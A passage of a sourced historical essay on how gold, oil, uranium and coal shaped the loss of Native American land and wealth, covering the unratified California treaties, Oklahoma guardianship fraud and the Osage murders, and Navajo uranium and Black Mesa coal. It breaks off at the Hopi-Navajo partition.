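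Sources differ on how much gold contributed to the Cherokee removal. LeeAnn Dreadfulwater, a project manager for the Cherokee Nation, calls it one of the biggest causes in CNHI's *Gold in Georgia precipitated removal of Cherokees to Oklahoma speaker says*, and Mooney wrote that the gold strike sealed the nation's doom. Crepelle (2025) emphasizes demand for land and Georgia's fury at the Cherokee constitution of 1827. Digital Library of Georgia's *Thar's gold in them thar hills* describes the gold rush as worsening an existing tragedy.

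The dates and the Creek comparison favour this last view. Georgia had claimed the land, annexed it and set a date for abolishing Cherokee law before the first newspaper report of gold, and it had just done much the same to the Creeks. Gold brought thousands of trespassers within months and gave the state a reason to send in an armed force, so it probably made removal come sooner and made it harsher.

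Gold may still have decided the outcome. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in a study of how Congress voted on removal, note that some historians doubt it was inevitable. The Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote, a margin thin enough for a secondary cause to be decisive. But that cause could also have been cotton prices or Jackson's election, and nobody has shown that any senator's vote depended on the mines.

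### Eighteen treaties in California

In California, gold brought most of the people who opposed the treaties. Several hundred thousand Native people had lived there before Europeans came. Spanish and Mexican missions had already caused many thousands of deaths along the coast, and after 1849 miners and settlers overran much of the rest of the state.

Congress authorised three commissioners, Redick McKee, George Barbour and Oliver Wozencraft, to make treaties. The historian Edward Castillo, quoted in The Desert Sun (2022), describes this as an attempt to stem chaos and mass murder. On 19 March 1851 the commissioners signed a treaty near the Mariposa River, at a camp described in the California Military Museum's *Camp Fremont*. Letters about the negotiations, available on Calisphere, include the argument that it was better to spend money feeding the Indians than fighting them.

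By early 1852 there were 18 treaties, which together reserved more than eight million acres, about 8% of the state. One set aside 227 square miles and promised cloth, iron, ploughs and a hundred milk cows, according to the Mechoopda Indian Tribe. In exchange, the Native signatories gave up all other claims to land, under a clause that Santa Clarita Valley History In Pictures describes as standard across the treaties. The United States stood to gain undisputed title to the other 92% of California.

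According to the Mechoopda, California's state senate and governor opposed reserving any land that might be good for farming or contain gold. President Millard Fillmore sent the treaties to the U.S. Senate on 1 June 1852, and the Senate rejected them in closed session on 8 July. The vote was unanimous, according to an 1854 governor's message that California Indian History reproduces.

The Senate's secrecy has become a large part of the story of the California treaties. The Desert Sun writes that senators ordered the Temecula treaty, one of the 18, to be kept secret for 52 years. The National Archives explains instead that Senate rules required confidentiality for all treaty business, and that the rejected texts were then forgotten. The governor's message supports the Archives' explanation, because he could discuss the rejection openly within two years. The texts themselves stayed confidential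 until 18 January 1905, according to the catalogue entry for the Office of Indian Affairs' *California. 18 treaties made with Indians in California, 1851, 1852* (1905).

The release of the treaties was also deliberate. Miller (2013), in *Primary Sources on C. E. Kelsey and the Northern California Indian Association*, credits it to Kelsey, a San Jose lawyer who was lobbying Congress to help Indians without land. He arranged for the treaties to be made public just as the Senate was about to vote on a survey of these Indians' living conditions.

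### Life without a treaty

Many groups had already kept their side of the agreement by moving to the promised tracts when the commissioners asked, and they waited there for ratification, according to NDN History Research's *The War of Extermination and Traditional Food Gathering by Tribes in California*. The rejection left them without their old land or a legal right to the new. The anthropologist Omer Stewart, quoted in Daily Kos' *Indians 101 The California treaties of 1851 1852* (2022), points out that without the treaties the federal government had no explicit legal obligation to them.

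Under California law, any resident could have an Indian arrested for loitering or for lacking a means of support. People whom settlers had driven off their land were the easiest to arrest. A justice of the peace could then hire the prisoner out to the highest bidder for up to four months. Employers routinely ignored the limit, according to Harvey Mudd College's *California Statehood and Federal Administration*, which describes a profitable trade in men, women and children.

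The federal government did create some reservations in the 1850s by executive action, the weakest kind of guarantee. Miller writes that opponents blocked some of them and officials moved or closed others once white settlers wanted the land. By 1900 northern California had only three reservations, at Hoopa, Round Valley and Tule River. Southern California eventually had about thirty small ones, according to the Forest History Society's *The establishment of national forests in California affected nonreservation Native Americans* (2018).

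Kelsey's campaign led Congress to provide $150,000 for land. Between 1906 and 1913 he bought 45 tracts, some without water or firewood. They totaled just over 7,500 acres, less than a thousandth of the treaty area. The rediscovered texts also started a drive for a legal settlement, which the National Park Service's *A History of American Indians in California* dates from 1905. The peoples of California had a strong grievance, since the government had taken almost the whole state without completing a purchase. Decades later they received money for the land, but the settlements did not restore the promised reservations.

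### How much gold explains in California

Gold explains more in California than in Georgia because it brought the settlers who opposed the treaties. Georgia already had farmers, a legislature and a federal pledge to end Indian land title there when the miners arrived. California became a state in 1850 largely because of the gold rush, and its legislature protested against the treaties within two years. Without gold, the commissioners might have reached California before the settlers did, and their treaties would have met much less resistance. The Sioux obtained their treaty in 1868, when few outsiders wanted the land.

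That does not mean the Senate rejected the treaties to keep the gold. The legislature also objected to reserving farmland, and by 1852 some of the people who had come for gold wanted to farm. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties, including the one signed at Temecula, hundreds of miles south of the main goldfields. The later pattern of reservations is consistent with gold having made things worse, since the north had most of the mining and ended up with few reserves. But the number of reserves does not show their size, and northern land also attracted farmers and loggers.

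Ratification would have given the signatories a recognised title and an eventual claim to compensation, though Congress could still have overridden these treaties as it did the Sioux one. Because unratified treaties have no legal force, a list of broken treaties would leave out California. It would therefore omit more than eight million acres that commissioners had promised, even though gold was a major cause of the loss.

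## How was Oklahoma's oil wealth taken from the people who legally owned it?

Thousands of Native Americans in Oklahoma held valid legal title to land with oil under it, unlike the peoples of California, who never got title to the land that the commissioners promised them. Yet many of the Oklahoma owners stayed poor while other people spent the proceeds.

The Cherokees had moved to what is now Oklahoma under the Treaty of New Echota, which promised that no state or territory would include their new land without their consent. The United States also forced the Choctaws, Chickasaws, Creeks and Seminoles out of the Southeast, and with the Cherokees they became known as the Five Tribes. Early in the twentieth century, drillers found rich oilfields under their land and under the neighbouring Osage reservation. The Five Tribes and the Osage held their oil under different rules, so comparing them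 shows how much the form of ownership mattered.

### Allotment and the Act of 1908

The Five Tribes owned their land in common, and Congress left them out of the General Allotment Act of 1887. But in 1893 it created a commission to negotiate allotment with them, and in 1898 it authorised the division of their land even where a tribe refused. Officials enrolled about 101,000 people and assigned parcels to them individually, including to children. The oil under a parcel generally belonged to its owner, so whether a child became rich might depend on which parcel they were assigned.

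At first, federal restrictions stopped most owners from selling or mortgaging their parcels. Oklahoma became a state in November 1907, despite the promise to the Cherokees, and its politicians wanted the restrictions lifted. Congress agreed in May 1908. The ancestry that officials had recorded for each owner now determined how much of their land they could sell.

| Recorded ancestry | What the owner could sell after the 1908 Act |
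|---|---|
| White by birth and enrolled through marriage, freed slaves of the tribes and their descendants, or less than half Indian | All of it |
| At least half but less than three-quarters Indian | Everything except a homestead |
| Three-quarters Indian or more | Nothing before 1931, unless the Secretary of the Interior approved |

Land without restrictions also became taxable, so people could lose it simply by failing to pay.

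The same Act put the property of minors (boys under 21 and girls under 18) under Oklahoma's county probate courts, which normally settle the estates of the dead. A county judge could appoint a guardian for a child, approve the sale or lease of the child's land, and decide what the guardian could charge. A court could also find an adult incompetent and appoint a guardian. When an owner died, most restrictions on the land lapsed, though heirs recorded as full-blooded still needed the county court's approval to sell.

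By about 1919, only some 15% of the Five Tribes' allotted land was still restricted. Over the previous six years, that land had produced 157 million barrels of oil and brought in about $20 million, or 13 cents a barrel. The unrestricted land produced much more, and the Interior Department had no say over who leased that oil or at what price.

### Guardians and their wards

The best-known exposure of this system is *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians* (Zitkala-Ša, Fabens and Sniffen, 1924), a report for the Indian Rights Association, a Philadelphia reform group. Zitkala-Ša, a Yankton Dakota writer also known as Gertrude Bonnin, went to Oklahoma in November 1923 to read court files and attend hearings. Her own account, *Help Indians Help Themselves*, describes an informal alliance of judges, lawyers, bankers, shopkeepers and professional guardians.

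Lawyers took some of the money in fees. One informant said that lawyers usually charged $10 to $25 for the papers needed to sell a dead relative's land, but charged Indians 10% of the sale price. A lawyer might also arrange for the Indian seller to receive only $1,500 of the $2,000 a buyer paid. The guardian of a blind Osage man transferred a house worth $2,400 to a sister-in-law for a dollar, and she sold it to the blind man for $4,800.

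Loans from an owner's estate could be even more profitable. The probate attorney who reviewed the guardian's statements for one girl's estate near Ardmore estimated that it had taken in about $151,000. The girl said she had received less than $15,000 of it. The estate lent $2,500 to a man who later went bankrupt, with only his signature as security. Other loans, of between $15,000 and $20,000, went to two people who wanted to buy the girl's royalty, her share of the income from her own oil.

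The estate of Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw child in McCurtain County, shows how a guardian could control a fortune without taking title to it. She had inherited several pieces of land from her mother. Her uncle and guardian sold some for $2,000, and the county judge allowed her $10 a month from the money. Then drillers found oil on twenty acres she still owned. Others pressed the uncle to resign, using threats and the offer of a reward he never got. In July 1921 the court replaced him with Jordan Whiteman, who owned the First National Bank of Idabel and whose attorney had helped bring about the resignation.

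Whiteman allowed Ledcie and her grandmother $15 of credit a month at a shop. They lived in a shack in the hills, and the grandmother walked about two and a half miles to buy their food. In the autumn of 1922 he tried to sell ten acres of the producing land for $2,000, though an appraiser had valued them at $90,000. The sale fell through, and the allowance rose to $200 a month, but according to Zitkala-Sa the two lived no better over the next year. When they came to Idabel in April 1923, Ledcie weighed about 47 pounds and had malaria. She gained 11 pounds in five weeks of treatment. An employee of the Indian service then placed her in a boarding school, but Whiteman demanded her back.

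Ledcie died that August. Her grandmother suspected poison and asked for an examination of the body, but Whiteman told her to bury it. The grandmother was Ledcie's only heir, and the court soon appointed a guardian for her too, over her protests. The oil land had passed by legal inheritance from Ledcie's mother to Ledcie and then to her grandmother, while other people controlled the money.

A guardian's power ended when a child came of age, but others could then pressure the new adult into signing away the land. Millie Naharkey, a girl from near Tulsa, owned oil land worth $150,000. In a 1923 complaint against a Tulsa lawyer, the federal government alleged that employees of an oil company had taken her out of the state in 1922, a few days before she could legally sign a deed. They gave her alcohol and kept her from contacting her former guardian, and the lawyer had her sign over the land for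 $1,000. Zitkala-Sa writes that one of the men raped her repeatedly.

These cases are allegations by Zitkala-Sa, a campaigner who was looking for abuses and wanted Congress to act. She often had only one side of the story. She presented the cases as typical of many others, but a handful of examples cannot show how common such abuse was. Nobody proved that Ledcie was poisoned. But she gave names, dates and sums that others could check, and part of her evidence came from federal investigators. According to the catalogue entry for the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924), the resolution that led to the hearings was introduced wholly because of her report.

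The historian Angie Debo gave a longer account in *And Still the Waters Run* (1940). According to Debo, dealers wanted farms, town lots and timber as well as oil, and used many of the same methods to get them. The University of Oklahoma's press had accepted the book but withdrew because it named prominent living Oklahomans who had profited.

### The Osage shares

The Osage had leased their entire reservation for oil exploration in 1896, so they knew it might hold oil when Congress divided it in 1906. They accepted allotment of the surface, at more than 600 acres a person, but kept the minerals in common. The Osage Act of 1906 reserved the mineral estate for the tribe for 25 years. Congress extended the period several times and made it permanent in 1978.

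The tribe leases the oil with federal approval. The United States holds the royalties and lease fees in a fund and divides the income among the holders of shares, called headrights. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received one headright. Children born after officials closed the roll in 1907 could get a share only by inheriting it. Someone whose parents both died might inherit parts of two shares, and a person who outlived a large family could hold several.

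Zitkala-Sa put the Osage oilfields' 1923 income at about $1 million a month, or around $5,400 a year for each headright if divided equally. At the peak in the mid-1920s, a headright paid roughly $13,000 a year, and a family with four or five was rich by the standards of the time.

Many Osages could not spend this income freely. Adults received all of it only if they had a certificate of competency, a federal finding that they could manage money. From 1921, Congress limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter, and the government held the rest, which at the peak was more than two-thirds of the income from a single headright. County courts also appointed guardians for Osages, as they did for members of the Five Tribes.

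Zitkala-Sa praised the federal superintendent highly and considered his accounts of the oil money scrupulously accurate. The Osage lost money after it left his office. She attended a hearing at Pawhuska, the county seat, about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Roberts was supposed to get $75 a week. Her guardian, L. T. Hill, told her she had no money and lent her a dollar or two at a time. He required her to buy everything at his shop, and charged her estate $2,750 for eight months of petrol, which his father-in-law sold.

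Roberts went to live with her parents in another county. Hill repossessed her car and furniture and put a notice in the newspaper warning people not to give her credit. When her baby fell ill, he refused to send money for a doctor, and the baby died. At the hearing, Hill's lawyer was the former judge who had appointed Hill, and the new judge dismissed her case within half an hour.

### The murders

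A living Osage could not easily sell a headright, but a husband, wife or child could inherit one, whether or not the heir was Osage. William Hale, a wealthy white cattleman, used this rule to direct a fortune towards his own family. His nephew Ernest Burkhart had married an Osage woman, Mollie Kyle. One of her sisters was shot dead in 1921, and their mother died that summer, probably of poison. In March 1923 a bomb killed another sister, that sister's husband and a servant. With each death Mollie stood to hold a larger part of the family's headrights, and Burkhart would have inherited from her.

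Federal agents eventually solved the case. Burkhart confessed in 1926, and in 1929 a jury convicted Hale of arranging the murder of Henry Roan, an Osage man whose life he had insured for $25,000. Hale received a life sentence but was paroled in 1947.

The usual count of Osages killed for their money in the early 1920s is about two dozen, including suspicious deaths. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the journalist David Grann found signs of many more, including deaths that doctors had put down to illness or drink. Few of these were investigated, and a high death rate among people with sudden wealth and plentiful bootleg whiskey does not by itself prove murder. The true number is very probably higher than the usual count, but any total would be a guess.

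In February 1925 Congress barred people with no Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osages who were at least half Indian, and barred anyone convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from the victim. But the law exempted existing marriages, including Burkhart's, so only a conviction would have kept him from inheriting. Osages of less than half Indian ancestry could still leave their headrights to anyone, and Congress did not return the headrights that had already gone to outsiders.

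### How much the form of ownership mattered

The 1906 Act protected the Osage from the fraud that Naharkey suffered. Nobody could get an Osage girl drunk and have her sign away an oil well, because the tribe owned the oil in common. A dishonest guardian could steal her income while he held the post, but he could not take the oil itself, and her heirs still had a claim to it. Every original member also got the same share, whether or not there was oil beneath his or her own parcel.

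But headrights gave outsiders a strong reason to marry Osages and then kill them. An outsider could often lease a Creek or Cherokee parcel, buy it cheaply or get the owner's guardian to sell it while the owner was alive, but could usually get a headright only through a death. People could inherit parcels too, so parcel owners also faced some danger, and Ledcie Stechi's grandmother suspected poison when the child died. Congress could have reduced the danger to the Osage by making each headright return to the tribe when its holder died. The Osage would still have had the oil, and outsiders would have had much less to gain by killing them.

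Oil does not explain why the Five Tribes lost most of their land. Congress set out to divide the land in 1893, twelve years before the Glenn Pool, the first of the great oil strikes on Creek land. By 1905 white settlers in the territory far outnumbered Indians, and they wanted farms, towns and a state government. The Glenn Pool may have added to the pressure to lift restrictions in 1908, but Congress lifted them on good farmland and poor pasture alike, and most of the people who lost their parcels had no oil. Where there was oil, theft became much more lucrative and sometimes violent.

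The Osage reservation offers a better comparison than most because the same people owned both the surface and the minerals. The tribe still owns the minerals, which were worth far more, while most of the surface, largely cattle pasture, has passed to other owners. Whether a guarantee survived seems to have depended more on what the law allowed individuals to sell than on what the property was worth. If value had mattered most, the tribe should have lost the minerals and kept the surface. The minerals' value still greatly affected the Osage, who kept the mineral estate but lost much of its income and a number of their relatives.

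### The mineral estate today

Roughly a quarter of all headrights now belong to non-Osages, including churches, universities and descendants of the white families who inherited shares a century ago. The United States remains trustee of the mineral estate. In 2011 it agreed to pay $380 million to settle a suit in which the Osage accused it of mismanaging their oil income and trust funds.

The reservation's legal status is less secure. In 2010 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Congress had disestablished it, so the land no longer legally counts as a reservation. Hanson (2026) reports in *Osage Nation Asks 10th Circ. To Revisit Boundary Ruling* that the tribe asked a federal judge in Oklahoma to set that ruling aside and appealed when he refused. The outcome does not affect the mineral estate, which rests separately on the 1906 Act.

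A dispute over a wind farm made clearer how well that Act protects the minerals. In 2010 a developer leased about 8,400 acres of surface in Osage County from six landholders. Wilson Pipestem is a former lawyer for the Osage Minerals Council, the tribal agency that negotiates mineral leases. He told Herrera (2024) that the companies had made agreements with the county and the landowners and avoided the Osage Nation. The tribe sued in 2011, arguing that the turbines would block access to its oil, but it lost the case.

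The companies had plenty of warning that they might need a mineral lease, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma found in *United States v. Osage Wind, LLC* (2024). In October 2013 the council wrote to them that the mineral estate included limestone, clay and other solid materials as well as oil, and that digging in it might require a federal permit or lease. Their law firm advised them that moving soil to build on leased land was not mining. A second memorandum repeated most of this advice but left out a paragraph acknowledging the rules on leasing Osage land for minerals other than oil and gas.

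Excavation began in September 2014, the month that subsidiaries of the Italian energy company Enel bought the project. Contractors dug 84 foundations, each about ten feet deep, used explosives at 82 of them, and crushed some of the rock to pack around the concrete. The Bureau of Indian Affairs told the companies to stop in October, and the tribe's acting chief asked them to suspend work in November. The companies kept working, and the United States sued later that month.

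The trial judge ruled in 2015 that this was not mining. The government, as trustee, declined to appeal, and the Minerals Council took over the case (E&E News, *In win for tribe, court says wind farm counts as 'mining'*). The council had not been a party to the case, but the Tenth Circuit let it appeal because of its unique interest in the minerals (Norman and Stuart, *United States v. Osage Wind*). The council won. Digging a hole for a building might not have needed a lease, but the court ruled that the contractors had engaged in mineral development by changing the size and shape of the rock so that it would help support the turbines (Ebel, *United States v. Osage Wind, LLC*, 2017).

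In December 2023 Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves ordered the companies to remove the turbines. She held that their continued refusal to obtain a lease interfered with Osage sovereignty, according to KGOU's *Tulsa federal judge orders removal of wind farm from Osage Nation* (2023). A year later she gave them until 1 December 2025 and awarded damages of $242,652 for the rock and $66,780 for trespass, plus about $3.8 million in lawyers' fees. The companies estimated that removal would cost $259 million.

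That difference explains why both sides fought so hard over removal. If the judge had awarded only money, the companies could have taken the minerals without asking and paid a sum afterwards that was trivial for a wind farm of this size. A removal order makes it very expensive to ignore the tribe, and lets the council set its own price for a lease or refuse to grant one. Under the plenary power doctrine, the tribe could not refuse the sale of its common land or set the price, but here it was dealing with a company rather than Congress.

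The companies appealed, and in March 2025 the judge suspended the removal order on condition that they post a $10 million bond (KGOU, 2025). Oklahoma's government supported the companies, arguing that they had not excavated anything for more than ten years and that leaving old rock in the ground does not turn a working wind farm into a mine, according to Osage News' *Oklahoma supports Enel’s appeal to keep wind turbines operating*. Lawyers for the United States, again siding with the Osage, had earlier asked for the turbines to stop immediately. In their filing, quoted in News On 6's *Legal Battle Over Wind Farm In Osage Nation Continues*, they complained that headright holders were being ignored every day that the companies earned money from the site. The Tenth Circuit's *January 2026 Term of Court* lists the appeal for argument on 20 January 2026.

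## What happened when land stayed reserved but uranium and coal were dug from it?

The Navajo did much better in acreage than the Osage or the Five Tribes. Their treaty of 1868 reserved about 3.5 million acres, and later orders and statutes enlarged the reservation roughly fivefold, to some 27,000 square miles. But for much of the twentieth century, companies dug uranium and coal from it with federal approval. They paid the tribe little for the coal, and the uranium waste made some of the land unsafe to live on.

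### The uranium boom

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme, offered a guaranteed price for all the uranium ore mined in the United States. Hundreds of mines opened on the Colorado Plateau, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, worked in them, according to ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter of a federal advisory committee's report on radiation experiments. To lease land for mining on the reservation, a company needed the consent of the Navajo Tribal Council and the approval of the Interior Department, the tribe's trustee. Many Navajos welcomed the work. George Tutt, a former miner quoted in *Once Upon a Mine* (Arnold 2014), felt lucky that he could walk to work when the railway jobs were as far away as Denver.

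Estimates of how much uranium ore left Navajo land differ widely. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Abandoned Mines Cleanup* now gives nearly 30 million tons for 1944 to 1986, but an older EPA page, *Addressing Uranium Contamination in the Navajo Nation*, gave nearly four million for the same years. Four million seems too low for a total, because two mining operations near Church Rock, New Mexico, together produced about 4.8 million tons, according to McCumber's *Uranium waste keeps Navajo families from returning home amid empty cleanup promises*. The lower figure may count only the ore that the government bought for weapons, which *Emerging Environmental Justice Issues in Nuclear Power and Radioactive Contamination* puts at more than four million tons. The companies left 523 abandoned mines on or near the reservation, ranging from holes dug by a single prospector to large commercial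 mines.

### What officials knew about radon

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in unventilated tunnels. Radon decays within days into solid particles, which stick to dust, lodge in a miner's lungs and irradiate them. In 1879 two researchers identified the disease killing miners on the German–Czech border as cancer, and by 1932 both countries had made it grounds for compensation. An American review in 1942 pointed to radon as the cause.

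The AEC therefore had good reason to worry from the start. In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist in its New York office, recommended that the AEC's contracts require mine operators to protect their workers' health. The same office was already enforcing exposure limits for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. AEC headquarters replied that it had no legal authority over the mines, and moved uranium buying from New York to Washington. ACHRE thought the essential difference between the two hazards was that beryllium made people ill quickly, which the newspapers noticed, while lung cancer from uranium mining took ten years or more to appear.

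The evidence soon became much stronger. After the Public Health Service surveyed four mines on the Navajo reservation, its engineer Duncan Holaday reported in February 1950 that radon levels were "beyond all expectations" and called for controls as soon as possible. In 1951 two scientists showed that radon's decay products were important, and counting them raised the estimated dose to miners' lungs 76-fold. Tests that year showed that ordinary ventilation would help.

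The health service did not tell the miners about the danger. It needed the owners' permission to enter most mines, and got it by agreeing not to alarm the men. In *Begay v. United States* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona found that officials feared many miners would quit and interrupt the supply of uranium. Government doctors examined the miners for years, using interpreters for those who spoke only Navajo, and told them of any abnormal results. But the earliest written warning about radiation that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959, which mentioned lung cancer but not how great the risk was.

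The mines on the reservation should have been easier to control than those on private land. A federal committee noted in 1959 that the Interior Department could inspect and enforce safety rules at mines on Indian land, but not at private mines. One Interior agency surveyed mines on Indian land from 1953 to 1958 and sent its findings to another for enforcement. The radiation doses of Navajo miners suggest that the department, the tribe's trustee, did not act effectively on those findings, although some of the men had also worked off the reservation.

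The government did not set an enforceable radon limit for the mines that supplied it until 1967. The judge in *Begay* accepted that officials had needed a reliable supply of uranium for national security. ACHRE found no evidence that officials had relied on this reason when they decided not to ventilate the mines, and it considered ventilation relatively cheap. Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines reportedly said in 1960 that a proposed radon limit would force 98% of the mines to suspend work. But Eisenbud had already told the AEC in 1956 that it controlled the price of ore and could raise it enough to pay for ventilation.

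White miners received much the same treatment. By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the roughly 4,100 miners in the government's study group, when about 75 such deaths would have been expected. The neglect therefore extended beyond reserved land, but the government's extra powers as trustee did little to prevent it there.

### The health studies

*Mortality among Navajo Uranium Miners* (Roscoe, Deddens and colleagues, 1995) followed 757 men from that study group, nearly all of them Navajo, from 1960 to 1990. Each had worked underground for at least a month. Lung cancer killed 34 of them, compared with the 10.2 expected from the death rates of non-white men in New Mexico and Arizona. Tuberculosis and a group of other lung diseases each killed 2.6 times as many men as expected. Smoking doesn't explain the cancers, since 59% of the men had never smoked, most of the others smoked lightly, and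 those who died of lung cancer had smoked about as much as the rest.

The study measured exposure in working level months, which combine the concentration of radon's decay products with the time a miner spends breathing them. The limit in force in 1995 allowed 120 working level months over a 30-year career. These men averaged 755 in little more than five years underground, and lung cancer deaths rose steeply with exposure.

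| Exposure (working level months) | Lung cancer deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 120–400 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 400–1,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 21 | 2.9 |

The men's overall death rate was slightly lower than expected, mainly because fewer died of heart and circulatory disease. Men fit enough to mine tend to be healthier than average, so the comparison may understate the harm.

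*Uranium mining and lung cancer among Navajo men* (Gilliland, Hunt and colleagues, 2000) examined 94 Navajo men in the two states who developed lung cancer between 1969 and 1993, and found that 63 had been uranium miners. It estimated that mining multiplied the risk by 28.6 (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 61.7), so mining accounted for most of the lung cancer among these men. Roscoe and colleagues found a much lower ratio of 3.3, probably in part because their comparison population included other miners and people from groups that smoked more.

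The waste's effects on people who never worked in a mine are harder to establish. The Navajo Birth Cohort Study began recruiting pregnant women in 2013 and planned to enroll up to 1,500. *Chronic Community Exposure to Environmental Metal Mixtures Is Associated with Selected Cytokines* reports that they had to be between 14 and 45, to have lived on the Navajo Nation for at least five years, and to let researchers follow their children for a year after birth. *Emerging Environmental Justice Issues in Nuclear Power and Radioactive Contamination* reports that 27% of the participants tested had high levels of uranium in their urine. This is evidence of exposure but not of illness, and some of the uranium may come from rock and water that contained it before mining began.

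An older study of Navajo births shows how hard the question is to answer. Arnold writes that children whose mothers lived near abandoned uranium sites were 1.83 times as likely to have certain birth defects and other problems. But the same problems were about twice as common among children whose mothers worked at an electronics plant, and some had no plausible connection with radiation.

### Paying the miners

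Navajo miners and their families sued the government in *Begay* and lost in 1984. The judge said their situation "cries for redress" but held that the United States was immune from the suit. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $100,000 to miners with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases. Claimants had to prove their radiation exposure, and widows needed documents such as marriage certificates, which many Navajo families did not have. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thought proof of time spent underground should be enough, and Congress loosened the rules in 2000.

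The Act still excluded people who had worked in uranium only after 1971, when the government was no longer buying the ore. WISE Uranium Project's *Compensation of Navajo Uranium Miners* records a 2019 bill that would have included them, one of several that failed. In 2024 the Senate passed a broader bill, but the House did not vote on it and the programme lapsed that June. Congress revived the programme in a tax and spending law in July 2025 and extended it to people who worked in the industry up to the end of 1990. Miners still receive $100,000, although inflation has cut the value of that sum by more than half since 1990. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

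### The Church Rock spill and the clean-up

Early on 16 July 1979, a dam gave way at the United Nuclear Corporation's uranium mill near Church Rock. About 94 million gallons of acidic, radioactive liquid and 1,100 tons of solid waste poured into the Puerco River. Arnold says the spill released three times as much radiation as the accident at Three Mile Island four months earlier. According to McCumber, cracks had appeared in the dam by December 1977, but the company kept milling and filled the pond beyond its designed capacity. The Navajo Nation asked New Mexico's governor to seek a federal disaster declaration, but he refused. The mill was next to the reservation rather than on it, so the tribe's title to its land gave it no control over the mill.

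Families near Church Rock are still waiting for the government to remove the waste, and most residents of the nearest settlement have left. In 2008 federal agencies ranked the Northeast Church Rock Mine as the most urgent of the 523 sites and planned to finish work there by 2011. Crews have since moved some contaminated soil away from houses, but only as far as the main waste pile. In August 2025 United Nuclear and General Electric agreed to move about a million cubic yards of waste to the old mill site over more than a decade, at a cost of nearly $63 million, according to EIN Presswire's *United Nuclear Corporation and General Electric to Perform $63M Cleanup*. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in July 2026, but according to McCumber, no one had moved any dirt that autumn.

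The neighbouring Quivira mines hold about as much waste. E&E News reports in *EPA announces Navajo Nation uranium waste cleanup plan* that in January 2025 the EPA approved a removal plan that would cost up to $183 million and take six to eight years. The work was due to start early that year, but the landfill meant to take the waste still had no permit in late 2026. McCumber (2026), in *New repository, techniques, resources and oversight hold keys to mining waste cleanup*, reports that the reservation has roughly 16 million cubic yards of waste and too few affordable places to put it. People live within a quarter of a mile of 73 of the sites.

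The Navajo Nation banned uranium mining and processing on its land in 2005, in a law that Brugge and Yazzie-Lewis link to this history in *The Navajo People and Uranium Mining*. There is now a dispute over whether one clean-up method amounts to mining. The tribe's own environmental agency wants to use pressurised water to separate uranium from up to 1,500 cubic yards of waste at the Old Church Rock Mine. Critics point out that Colorado regulators treat this method as uranium extraction, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Navajo EPA wants to use controversial technology for uranium cleanup*.

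Trucks have also carried uranium ore across the reservation despite the ban. In July 2024 the company Energy Fuels began hauling ore from a mine near the Grand Canyon, and the Navajo president ordered the tribal police to stop the trucks. Under a January 2025 agreement, the company resumed hauling with restrictions on routes and hours, and promised to remove some of the old mine waste.

The trucks go to Energy Fuels' mill at White Mesa, Utah, the last conventional uranium mill in the country. A federal ban on Russian uranium has revived the mill's business, and data centres are adding to demand for nuclear power. *A uranium revival brings new worries to tribal lands* (Bailey, 2026) describes a Ute Mountain Ute resident five miles away who says he watches 15 to 20 trucks come and go. State regulators say the local drinking water is safe, but many residents buy their water. Energy Fuels plans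 to more than double the mill's production in 2026, and the mill is due to receive the most radioactive waste from Northeast Church Rock.

### The Black Mesa coal leases

Black Mesa is a plateau in northern Arizona with thick coal seams near the surface. Part of it lies in a rectangle of about 2.5 million acres that President Chester Arthur reserved by executive order in 1882 for the Hopi and any other Indians the Secretary of the Interior might settle there. Several hundred Navajos were already living in the area.

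A subsidiary of the Peabody Coal Company signed a lease with the Navajo in 1964 for land that was theirs alone. In 1966 it signed leases with the Navajo and the Hopi for coal they owned jointly inside the rectangle reserved in 1882. The 1964 and 1966 leases covered about 65,000 acres. Under the 1964 lease the Navajo received at most 37.5 cents a ton, however high the price of coal rose, and the Interior Secretary could not adjust the rate for twenty years. By 1984 the tribe was getting about 2% of what Peabody earned from the coal. Since 1977 Congress had required at least 12.5% for surface-mined coal on federal land.

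The water terms were also poor. Peabody mixed crushed coal with water and pumped it through a 273-mile pipeline to a power plant in Nevada. This used more than a billion gallons a year from an aquifer that supplied Hopi and Navajo wells and springs. The legal scholar Charles Wilkinson, in *Fire on the Plateau* (1999), gives the original price as $1.67 per acre-foot (about 326,000 gallons). The leases let the Interior Secretary stop the pumping if it endangered the tribes' supply, but the pumping continued until the power plant closed at the end of 2005.

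The Hopi negotiated through John Boyden, a Salt Lake City lawyer who had represented them since the early 1950s. Wilkinson found in Boyden's own papers that his firm had also worked for Peabody while he was advising the Hopi on the lease. The Hopi were entitled to advice from someone with no interest in pleasing the buyer. But the conflict does not fully explain the poor terms, because the Navajo had a different lawyer and also accepted a low fixed royalty. The Interior Department, then led by Stewart Udall, approved all the leases. Udall later represented the Navajo miners in *Begay*.

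### The partition and the relocation

By the 1950s the Navajos in the rectangle far outnumbered the Hopi. Officials had limited the Hopi to a grazing district of about 630,000 acres around their villages, roughly a quarter of the reservation. In 1958 Congress allowed the tribes to sue each other over who owned the land. A federal court ruled in *Healing v. Jones* (1962) that the Hopi alone owned the grazing district and that the tribes had equal, undivided rights to the remaining 1.8 million acres and the minerals beneath them. The court said it had no power to divide the shared land.

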